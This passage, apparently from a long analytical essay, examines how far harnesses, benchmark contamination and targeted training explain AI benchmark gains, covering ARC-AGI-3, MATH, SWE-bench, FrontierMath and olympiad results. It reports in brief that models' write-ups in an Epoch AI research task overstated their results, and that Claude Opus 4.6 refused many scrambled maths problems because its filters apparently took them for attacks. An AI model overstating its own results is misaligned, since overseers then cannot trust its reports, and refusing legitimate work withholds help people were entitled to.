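| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
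| Gain from the model | 55 points | about 70 points | |

The headline scores, 7.8% and 99.9%, differ by 92 points. The model accounts for 55 of those points (60%) if we change it before the harness, and about 70 (76%) if we change the harness first. There isn't one correct answer because the two changes interact. A better memory helps more when the model can use it.

The squared scoring rule doesn't explain this result. If we take square roots, which roughly converts the scores back into relative numbers of actions, the model accounts for 71% of the gain in the first order and 63% in the second. The result isn't very sensitive to the estimate either. The harness would account for half the jump only if Sol scored about 54% with the adapter and we changed the harness first.

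The effort setting matters far more. Sol's 7.8% came from its maximum setting, so Astra's maximum is the natural comparison. At low effort, Astra scored only ten points more than Sol in the standard harness, and the adapter added another 80 points. Someone who saw only those runs would have attributed nearly all of the jump to software.

Even at maximum effort, the model's share reflects note-taking as well as reasoning. A score in the standard harness depends heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a different skill from working out the rules of a game. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for their precision and density. OpenAI may well have trained Astra to take notes, since it launched the model with a new feature in its coding software that has it keep notes when its context fills up. The estimated 70-point difference with the adapter, where notes matter less, suggests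 that Astra had also improved at the games themselves.

### Training on similar games

Some of that improvement may have come from practice. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI writes that the changed harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The footnote doesn't cover the model's training, and OpenAI doesn't disclose elsewhere in the announcement whether it trained Astra on games of this kind. In 2024 the company told ARC Prize that o3 had trained on ARC puzzles. Not disclosing this for Astra isn't evidence of targeted training, but OpenAI knew the public games well by September, having published its own analysis of them in July.

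In a February post, which a reader quoted in the thread under intenex's comment, Chollet predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. Chollet also expected scores to "go up fast" if the big companies targeted it as they had ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's result, Chollet recalled giving the same forecast at the launch in March, with the condition that it "depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". Saturation had taken six months, which Chollet saw as a sign that progress was about twice as fast as expected.

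Early saturation could mean that general ability grew faster than expected, or that developers targeted the benchmark more than Chollet had assumed. He never said how much targeting he had allowed for in his one-year forecast, and no company has disclosed how much it did.

The hidden games limit what practice could achieve, because a model trained on thousands of invented games would still have to discover the particular rules of each hidden one. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra did this with 52% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. But practice could teach a routine that works in most games of this kind, such as trying each key once, noting what moves, and looking for a pattern to match. People bring similar habits from other video games, so a model that has learned them isn't cheating, but its score is then weaker evidence of how it would handle a wholly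 different kind of task.

### Whether a harness's memory belongs to the model

Strictly speaking, no harness is part of the architecture. But harnesses supply very different things, and some change what a score implies about the network much more than others.

The adapter mostly returns text that the model wrote itself, and text is all that a standard transformer carries from one forward pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on written working apply to a model that can reread all its earlier steps, so deleting the reasoning after each move removes the memory those results depend on. OpenAI's models keep their reasoning throughout a task during training, and the human testers also kept their thoughts between moves. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a better guide to what the architecture can do than its 62.7%.

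Summaries are a slightly harder case because the model writes them, but the software decides when. They let the model play games that would otherwise be too long for its context. Success with summaries shows that the network can do each stretch of the work and describe its progress well enough to continue, but not that it could handle the whole record at once.

Running code makes a bigger difference. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The search then ran as ordinary software, outside the network. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

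In the extreme case, a harness can supply the answer. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. This result shows that the smaller model can follow good instructions, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have discovered the rules itself.

Chollet made a similar distinction in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to any customer, provided that the organisers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize still uses the standard harness as a common test for every company's models, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its visible notes. That is a reasonable requirement for a general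 intelligence, but a model that fails it may still have an architecture capable of solving the games.

Lost memory may explain one failure ARC Prize found in its spring replays, where models finished a level but didn't apply what they should have learned from it. It doesn't explain as well why the models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5, for example, played one as if it were Breakout.

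## Experiments that put test material into the training data

OpenAI's silence about Astra's training data is normal. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at 30 language models and found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Anyone could check the overlap for four of those because the developers had released the training data, but outsiders had to rely on the developers' own statistics for the other five.

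For most models, nobody outside the company that built them can measure how much leaked questions raised a score. But researchers can train their own models, deliberately include test material in the training data, and measure how scores change.

### Copies of the test

Rylan Schaeffer, who had argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities come from the choice of measure, later led the experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). His team trained dozens of small transformers, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with up to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing from a list.

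Adding up to ten copies of the test problems to the training data barely affected the scores. At about 100 copies, the models went from solving almost nothing to solving nearly everything. But they had only memorised the text. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero, the level of uncontaminated models.

With a single copy of the test in their training data, nearly all the models predicted its text better than they would have after any amount of training without it, according to the researchers' extrapolation. A model can therefore predict a test's text unusually well without scoring any higher on it.

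Later training weakened the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on up to 16 times as much fresh text, heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions, while clean models became better. They also trained the models on MATH's official practice problems, which helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those that had seen more. The contaminated models got better at new problems, but they lost more by forgetting the memorised solutions. A falling test score after further training can therefore be a sign that the earlier score was inflated.

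Models also recited memorised solutions less reliably when the software picked tokens with some randomness, as it usually does. Going from no randomness to a standard amount roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can throw off a recitation, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, so accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies of the test material, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so they probably don't get their scores by reciting whole solutions, though they could still have memorised the final answers.

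### The Qwen2.5 episode

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Even rewarding wrong answers raised the score. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama models.

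In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included the MATH-500 test problems, so they gave the model the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5 reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

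Random rewards can bring out memorised answers because the training algorithm limits how far each update may change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. On average, random updates then make the model more confident in tokens it already strongly favours. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward changes roughly cancel out. The model already strongly favoured most of the correct answers to MATH-500.

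Some of the gain came simply from a starting score that was too low. Qwen's base model scored much worse when the researchers put the questions in its official chat format, and reinforcement learning recovered much of that loss.

To test Qwen on problems it had not already seen, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, such as a chain of ten additions, multiplications and divisions. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved Qwen until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined the model.

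The researchers concluded that contamination explained the original result. It very likely explains much of that result, but the clean test also changed the task from competition problems to long sums. Shao's group had suggested that random rewards strengthen useful habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. Such a habit might help with competition problems but not with long sums. New competition problems of the same kind would have been a better control.

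### Equivalents of the test questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for soft contamination in Olmo 3, a model whose training data Ai2 has published. They searched all the data from its later training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data.

Another model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. The researchers took the training examples closest to each test question and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the question. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

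The CodeForces figure is less reliable than it looks, because the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a hand-checked sample. With 100 comparisons per problem, even a 1.4% false-alarm rate would lead to 76% of problems being flagged by chance. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs, which should have removed many errors. Chance matters much less if we count only each problem's closest match, and by that count 28% of CodeForces problems had an equivalent. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because about 40% of the sampled close matches were equivalents. It is also unsurprising, since one MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done.

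Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half of a test's questions, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test. The tests included MuSR, which asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles.

| Test | Score before | Trained on | Half used in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
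|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | 66.0% | equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

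On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points both on questions it had seen in training and on questions it had not. The improvement therefore came from practice with the type of question, or perhaps with Claude's way of answering it, which makes this a case of targeted training.

The researchers call such gains shallow because the gains did not extend to related tests, but the evidence for this is weak. Olmo scored close to chance on the detective stories they paired with MuSR, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. They paired ZebraLogic with school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The MBPP result is evidence against their view, since training on equivalents raised the score on a different programming test more than it did on MBPP.

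A further experiment added equivalents of test questions at a rate meant to be realistic. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with equivalents of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three models with seven to nine billion weights scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the equivalents. However, the rate of four equivalents per question in 10,000 examples came from MBPP, and the search had found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo's data. The equivalents also made up 5% of the examples, so 20 tests at that rate would fill the whole training set.

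### Giving every model the same practice

If testers can't stop developers from preparing models for a test, they can give every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed this in July 2024. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), they compare such preparation to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude did better at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

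They took 56 base models and modelled each one's accuracy *A* as

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 exercises for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

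Leaked answers can't easily explain the newer models' original leads. On two other tests, the newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored them by which answer they gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, because they had become better at that format.

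After 64,000 practice examples, models also needed only about one twenty-third as much computation to start beating chance on MMLU. This threshold had remained when researchers in the debate over emergence changed how they measured performance, so it depended at least partly on how much the models had practiced.

The newer models' higher scores did not reflect greater ability for the same amount of computation, so they were poor evidence of an architectural breakthrough. The older models' earlier failures were also poor evidence of an architectural limit, because a modest amount of practice raised many of them from guessing to well above chance.

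Later work has supported the method and found a weakness in it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models for each of 24 tests before scoring them. Without this training, two tests ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. With it, they agreed about 88% of the time, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the apparent difference in what models were good at seems to have come from their earlier training.

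The result depends on the choice of training examples, which is a weakness of this method. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from different sources, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions, without the answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

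They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. After equal practice, the gap nearly disappeared. One model that stayed ahead had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. So training on a better model's reasoning may add something that practice alone does not.

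Qwen2.5 is the model that could recite MATH-500. Rewarding it for giving consistent answers may have helped the base model catch up by bringing out memorised answers, much as random rewards did. But Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern with Llama models and on other tests, including one with problems from 2025, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Nobody has applied equal practice to the leading commercial models, since that would require access to their weights. Practice can also start well before the final stages of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and selects the highest-ranked for pretraining. Even those documents only moderately resemble any example, so a search for copied questions would not flag them.

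### Looking for contamination from outside

The standard way to filter test material out of training data is to search for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the equivalents of test problems they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Filters can also miss exact copies. Ai2 had filtered Olmo 3's data, but about half of ZebraLogic remained word for word in the reinforcement learning set until the researchers pointed it out.

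Asking a model to complete partial questions requires no access to the training data and rarely gives a false positive. When shown 60% of each question, neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama completed any problems from the newest tests. When shown 80%, they completed between 4% and 17%, because the endings were easier to guess. The method only detects memorised wording, so it can't rule out that a model was trained on equivalent questions. The colour names that Gemini used for ARC puzzles similarly suggest familiarity with them.

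Hiding a single word or answer option is a far less reliable way to detect memorisation. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search found 13.8% of them online together with their answers. When they hid one word of the question or one wrong option and asked six models to fill it in, they flagged 72.5% of questions on average. They assumed that a model that had never seen a question would almost never guess the missing word. But language models learn to predict words from context, so the true rate of memorisation could be much lower. The web search could undercount, because it covers only part of what a model may have read.

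*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a noise audit. One copy of a model passes a question to a second copy, which must answer without seeing the original. In the noisy version, up to nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material before passing it on. Damaging a question should not make it easier, so the researchers treat a higher score in the noisy version as a sign that fragments of the question triggered a memory. With eight noisy copies, 10 of 12 models scored higher than they did without noise.

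The comparison is unfair because the noisy version used eight copies of each question and the clean version used only one. Eight noisy copies may contain more useful information than one clean copy, especially if some add hints about the solution. When both versions used one copy, noise turned 150 right answers wrong and 112 wrong answers right. A fair test would compare eight noisy copies with eight faithful ones. Song and colleagues also did not test the audit on models known to be clean or contaminated, so its error rate is unknown.

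### How large a jump contamination can explain

Training on exact copies of test questions can raise scores by almost any amount, but only on the questions that leaked. Testing on hidden questions prevents this as long as they stay hidden, and researchers retest models on newly written questions for the same reason. Training on equivalent questions, or targeted training, can raise scores on hidden questions too. In these experiments, the gains on unseen questions reached about 22 points, for Olmo 3 on MuSR and, on average, for older models given practice in school mathematics.

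Claude Opus 5's 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is about that size. Astra's 55-point lead over Sol in the same harness is more than twice as large. But points on different tests are not comparable, especially given ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, so the larger lead doesn't show that Astra's gain came from something else. None of these experiments involved games or thousands of hours of practice in simulated environments.

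The size of the models is another reason for caution. In Schaeffer's largest model, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text. Some runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, so MATH would have to appear more than 400,000 times to reach the same share. If the effect depends on that share, accidental leaks should matter much less in the largest models. But bigger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, so the number needed may fall as models grow. They also lost the benefit sooner when they went on to train on fresh text, though, and companies now train on far more text per weight than Schaeffer's group did at first.

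The small models also had no mathematical ability for the leaked solutions to build on. A model that can already follow a proof might learn a method from a leaked solution and use it elsewhere, so part of its gain would be real. Practice probably also has diminishing returns. In the 2024 comparison, newer models gained little from extra exercises, presumably because they had already trained on so many. A leading model may therefore gain little from practice on a familiar kind of test but a great deal on a new kind, where sudden jumps attract the most attention.

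## Questions whose answers cannot have been in the training data

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended. Testers have used this to check suspicious scores, at first by writing new questions in the style of an old test.

### School mathematics with new numbers

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote for Scale AI without help from any language model. The team matched the two sets by the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. When people were given four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

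Accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests they had memorised parts of it. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no gap. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had removed the test questions only from that model's training data, and inferred that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Leaked questions therefore explain only a small part of the high scores on GSM8K. Targeted training could explain more, because practice on this type of problem would raise scores on both the old and the new questions.

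A few months later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the original questions and 79% on the new versions. GPT-4o scored 95% on both.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. In one question, Oliver picks a given number of kiwis on each of three days, five of the kiwis are smaller than average, and the task is to find the total. Some models subtracted the five. With remarks like this in the questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 63% and o1-preview's to 77%. The Apple team concluded that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason formally.

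That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the drops from new numbers are statistically insignificant when the two sets of questions are compared properly. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions but reject the assumptions. The drops from irrelevant clauses are too large to dismiss this way, but some of the clauses are not clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A person might well subtract the donated items too, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. Without human scores on the same questions, it's hard to say how much of the drop is a failure of reasoning.

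Results for newer models depend heavily on how the testers change the questions. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026), software chose new numbers for GSM8K problems, and three open models lost between 12 and 26 points. The size of the drop is surprising because GPT-4o had lost almost nothing on Apple's hand-made templates two years earlier. One reason may be that the researchers changed only problems that a model had already answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, so the score would have dropped somewhat even on a second attempt at the same problems. The researchers also used a language model to help rewrite the questions, and some faulty ones may have remained after they filtered out suspect ones. On two sets of shorter and simpler problems, most scores stayed near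 or above 98%.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the versions of each question on which a model's working strayed furthest from its own correct solutions. Scores fell up to five times as much on these as on random versions. The models all dated from 2024. This kind of search shows how unreliable a model can be at its worst, which matters to anyone who wants to use it, but random versions are a better check on whether an old score was inflated.

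The leading commercial models of spring 2026 were much more robust. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from the AIME, the American school competition, in 13 ways. They reversed the words, wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle, or mixed two problems letter by letter, and explained the trick to the model each time. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8%, while the scores of two smaller open models fell by about half. Claude Opus 4.6's score also fell by about half, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attack.

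These disguises leave the answer unchanged, so a model that decodes the problem can still give a memorised answer. GPT-5.4's result shows that the model does not depend on familiar formatting, but it may still have seen the problems before. Changing the numbers is a better test for memorised answers.

### Familiar exercises in obscure languages

Another approach is to keep the problem and change the programming language of the answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 programming exercises, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which models must solve in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change them one at a time. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. GitHub, the main public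 site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Companies also have little reason to train models on languages with no commercial use.

The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python. In the obscure languages, with the manual in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2%, and none solved anything above the easiest of the four levels. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page described this as "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities".

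Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) found that the ceiling no longer held. This study gave models a workspace where they could keep files and run programs without limit. It dropped the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. Each model could submit three solutions per exercise and saw only how many of the six hidden tests each solution passed. Both studies tested GPT-5.4.

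| Language | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 with a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

As with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, the software around the model accounted for most of the difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves, which let them name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck exercises to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five it had solved in the first study, so being able to run and correct programs also helped a great deal.

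Weaker models could not easily adopt the trick. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck exercises with or without a written description of it. When given a small library of Python helpers that contained no solutions, it solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. So Sonnet seems to have been unable to build the tools, while Haiku couldn't use them well either.

The new results also cast doubt on the original explanation that models fail because they have seen so little code in these languages. Whitespace, with 125 labelled projects, is much rarer than Brainfuck, yet Sonnet solved every Whitespace exercise and only 15% of the Brainfuck ones. Once models could run their programs, a language's awkwardness seems to have mattered more than its rarity.

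These results are good evidence that a model can apply known methods in a notation it has barely seen. They are weaker evidence about its ability to find new methods, because the exercises are standard ones that the models could already solve in Python.

### New olympiad problems

Mathematics competitions provide new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. The MathArena project at ETH Zurich tests models on these problems soon after each contest, and its leaderboard flags any model released after it. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, whose problems had been online for a year or more.

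Unlike the AIME, which requires only numerical answers, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each require full proofs for six problems. Models at first did very badly on both olympiads. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that human experts marked several reasoning models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release, and that most of the models scored below 5%.

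| Contest | Systems | Best score | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | released models | under 30% | human experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | released models | just under 40% | human experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 83% (gold-medal level) | former medallists for OpenAI, IMO coordinators for Google DeepMind |
| USAMO, March 2026 | released models | 95% | three AI models |

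The last row comes from Enterprise DNA, which reports MathArena's 2026 results. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The change from human to AI markers makes the years harder to compare, and a panel of models may miss gaps that a mathematician would catch. But the panel gave Opus 4.6 less than half the marks, so it did not mark every model generously. The contest is also a small sample, with six problems worth about 17 percentage points each, though the rise from under 30% to 95% still equals about four more complete proofs.

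Leaked answers are a very unlikely explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and the contest ended on 22 March. For the problems to have been in the model's training data, somebody would have had to leak them from the organising committee before the contest.

Targeted training is a much more plausible contributor. Decades of olympiad problems are available with full solutions, and a company can have one model write proofs and another mark them. Google DeepMind said it gave its 2025 system a curated collection of solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. This practice may have mattered more because earlier reasoning models had learned largely from problems with a single checkable answer. GPT-5 averaged 91% on four answer-only contests, while the best model in the same study scored under 40% on the IMO. Some of the later rise may therefore come from learning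 to write a complete argument rather than from having better ideas.

Human contestants prepare in much the same way, and practice does not supply the idea that a new problem needs. The results therefore show that training can produce a model that proves new olympiad theorems, but they can't establish how much practice this took or how well the skill carries over to problems unlike those in olympiads.

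### Two tests with doubtful independence

A private test avoids public leaks, but its owner decides who sees it. Balunovic and colleagues give FrontierMath as an example. OpenAI paid for this set of very hard problems, but Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and began to prepare a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

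The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following spring. That model differed from the one in the announcement, and the problem set had also changed, so the result does not prove that OpenAI misused its access.

The held-out problems in the hardest tier give a more direct check for memorisation. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in that tier, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. If the model had relied on memorised solutions, it should have done better on the 28. The held-out problems may happen to be easier, so access could still have helped a little.

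By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the hardest tier and 50% on the three lower ones. If the 50% comes from the first version of those tiers, it was already close to 57%, the highest score possible with the faulty problems, and corrections would explain part of any later jump.

SWE-bench Verified had a more serious problem with leaks. It consists of 500 bug reports from popular open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Developers had already fixed the bugs in public, so the answers were on the web from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the task, for some of the bugs.

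OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who fixed every bug without guessing or already knowing the unstated details those tests require would score about 84%. Yet Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% in July 2026. A model can pass a faulty test by guessing the original developers' choices or remembering them. Gains above roughly 84% are therefore poor evidence of better programming.

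OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI that includes unpublished tasks and code from private companies. Models with similar scores on the older benchmark can perform very differently in the obscure languages. Sharma and colleagues list Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, at 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 at 79.6%. With a workspace, Kimi averaged 11% in the obscure languages and Opus averaged 87%. The two models used different harnesses, but Opus did about as well when the researchers ran it in Kimi's harness on two of the languages.

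### Problems that nobody had solved

The people who set a contest already know the answers, but the open research problems that OpenAI gave to an unreleased model had no known answers to leak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or advanced 372 of them, or about 9%. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error.

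The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lenient grading therefore can't explain these successes, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Retrieval is an especially poor explanation for the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, because a model that repeated the prevailing view would have defended the hypothesis. The proof of VP ≠ VNP confirmed what most experts expected, but nobody had known how to prove it. It shows that the permanent of a large matrix cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, which has a very similar formula, can.

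Systems built around language models can find proofs that experts had looked for and missed. It is much less clear that the transformer architecture already had the capacity for this, because OpenAI has not published the architecture of the model behind the October manuscripts. The surrounding software also matters, because a single prompt can start a long process in which many copies of a model propose, check and discard ideas.

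The 9% success rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on who chose the problems and how. Specialists have tried and failed for decades to solve some open problems, while others remain open mainly because few people have tried them. "Progress" can mean anything from solving a small special case to finding nearly the whole answer. The success rate also doesn't account for the resources used, which matter for claims about efficiency.

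The other 91% of the problems do not mark the limit of the architecture either, since some may need more computation or a better harness, and a few may have no solution of the kind people hoped for. A list of problems that outsiders set in advance, with the same budget for each new model, would measure progress more fairly.

Checking an idea is much harder in AI research than in mathematics because it takes costly experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 only 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

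This fits Chollet's view that reasoning models do best where they can check answers exactly. But it is a single task, and the human standard was demanding because researchers publish the methods that work and seldom mention the ones that don't. The models had to match a success that may have followed many human failures. The test also used different models from the one that wrote the October manuscripts, so the two results may differ partly because the models differ in ability.

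Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which came closer to the human method but did not fully match it. Both had already learned about the method in training, so recall may explain some or all of their improvement. A fair repeat would need a method that was still unpublished when the models finished training.

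## Changing the training or the architecture and keeping the test

New questions can rule out memorised answers, but they can't show whether an ability came from a network's design or its training. Researchers who have a model's weights can separate the two by training one network in different ways, or training different networks in the same way, and giving the same test each time.

### One attempt or many

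Reasoning models start out as base models, so the simplest comparison is between a base model and its own later version. A single attempt at each problem is a poor basis for this, because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries usually looks the same as one that never succeeds. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

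pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 92% in 256.

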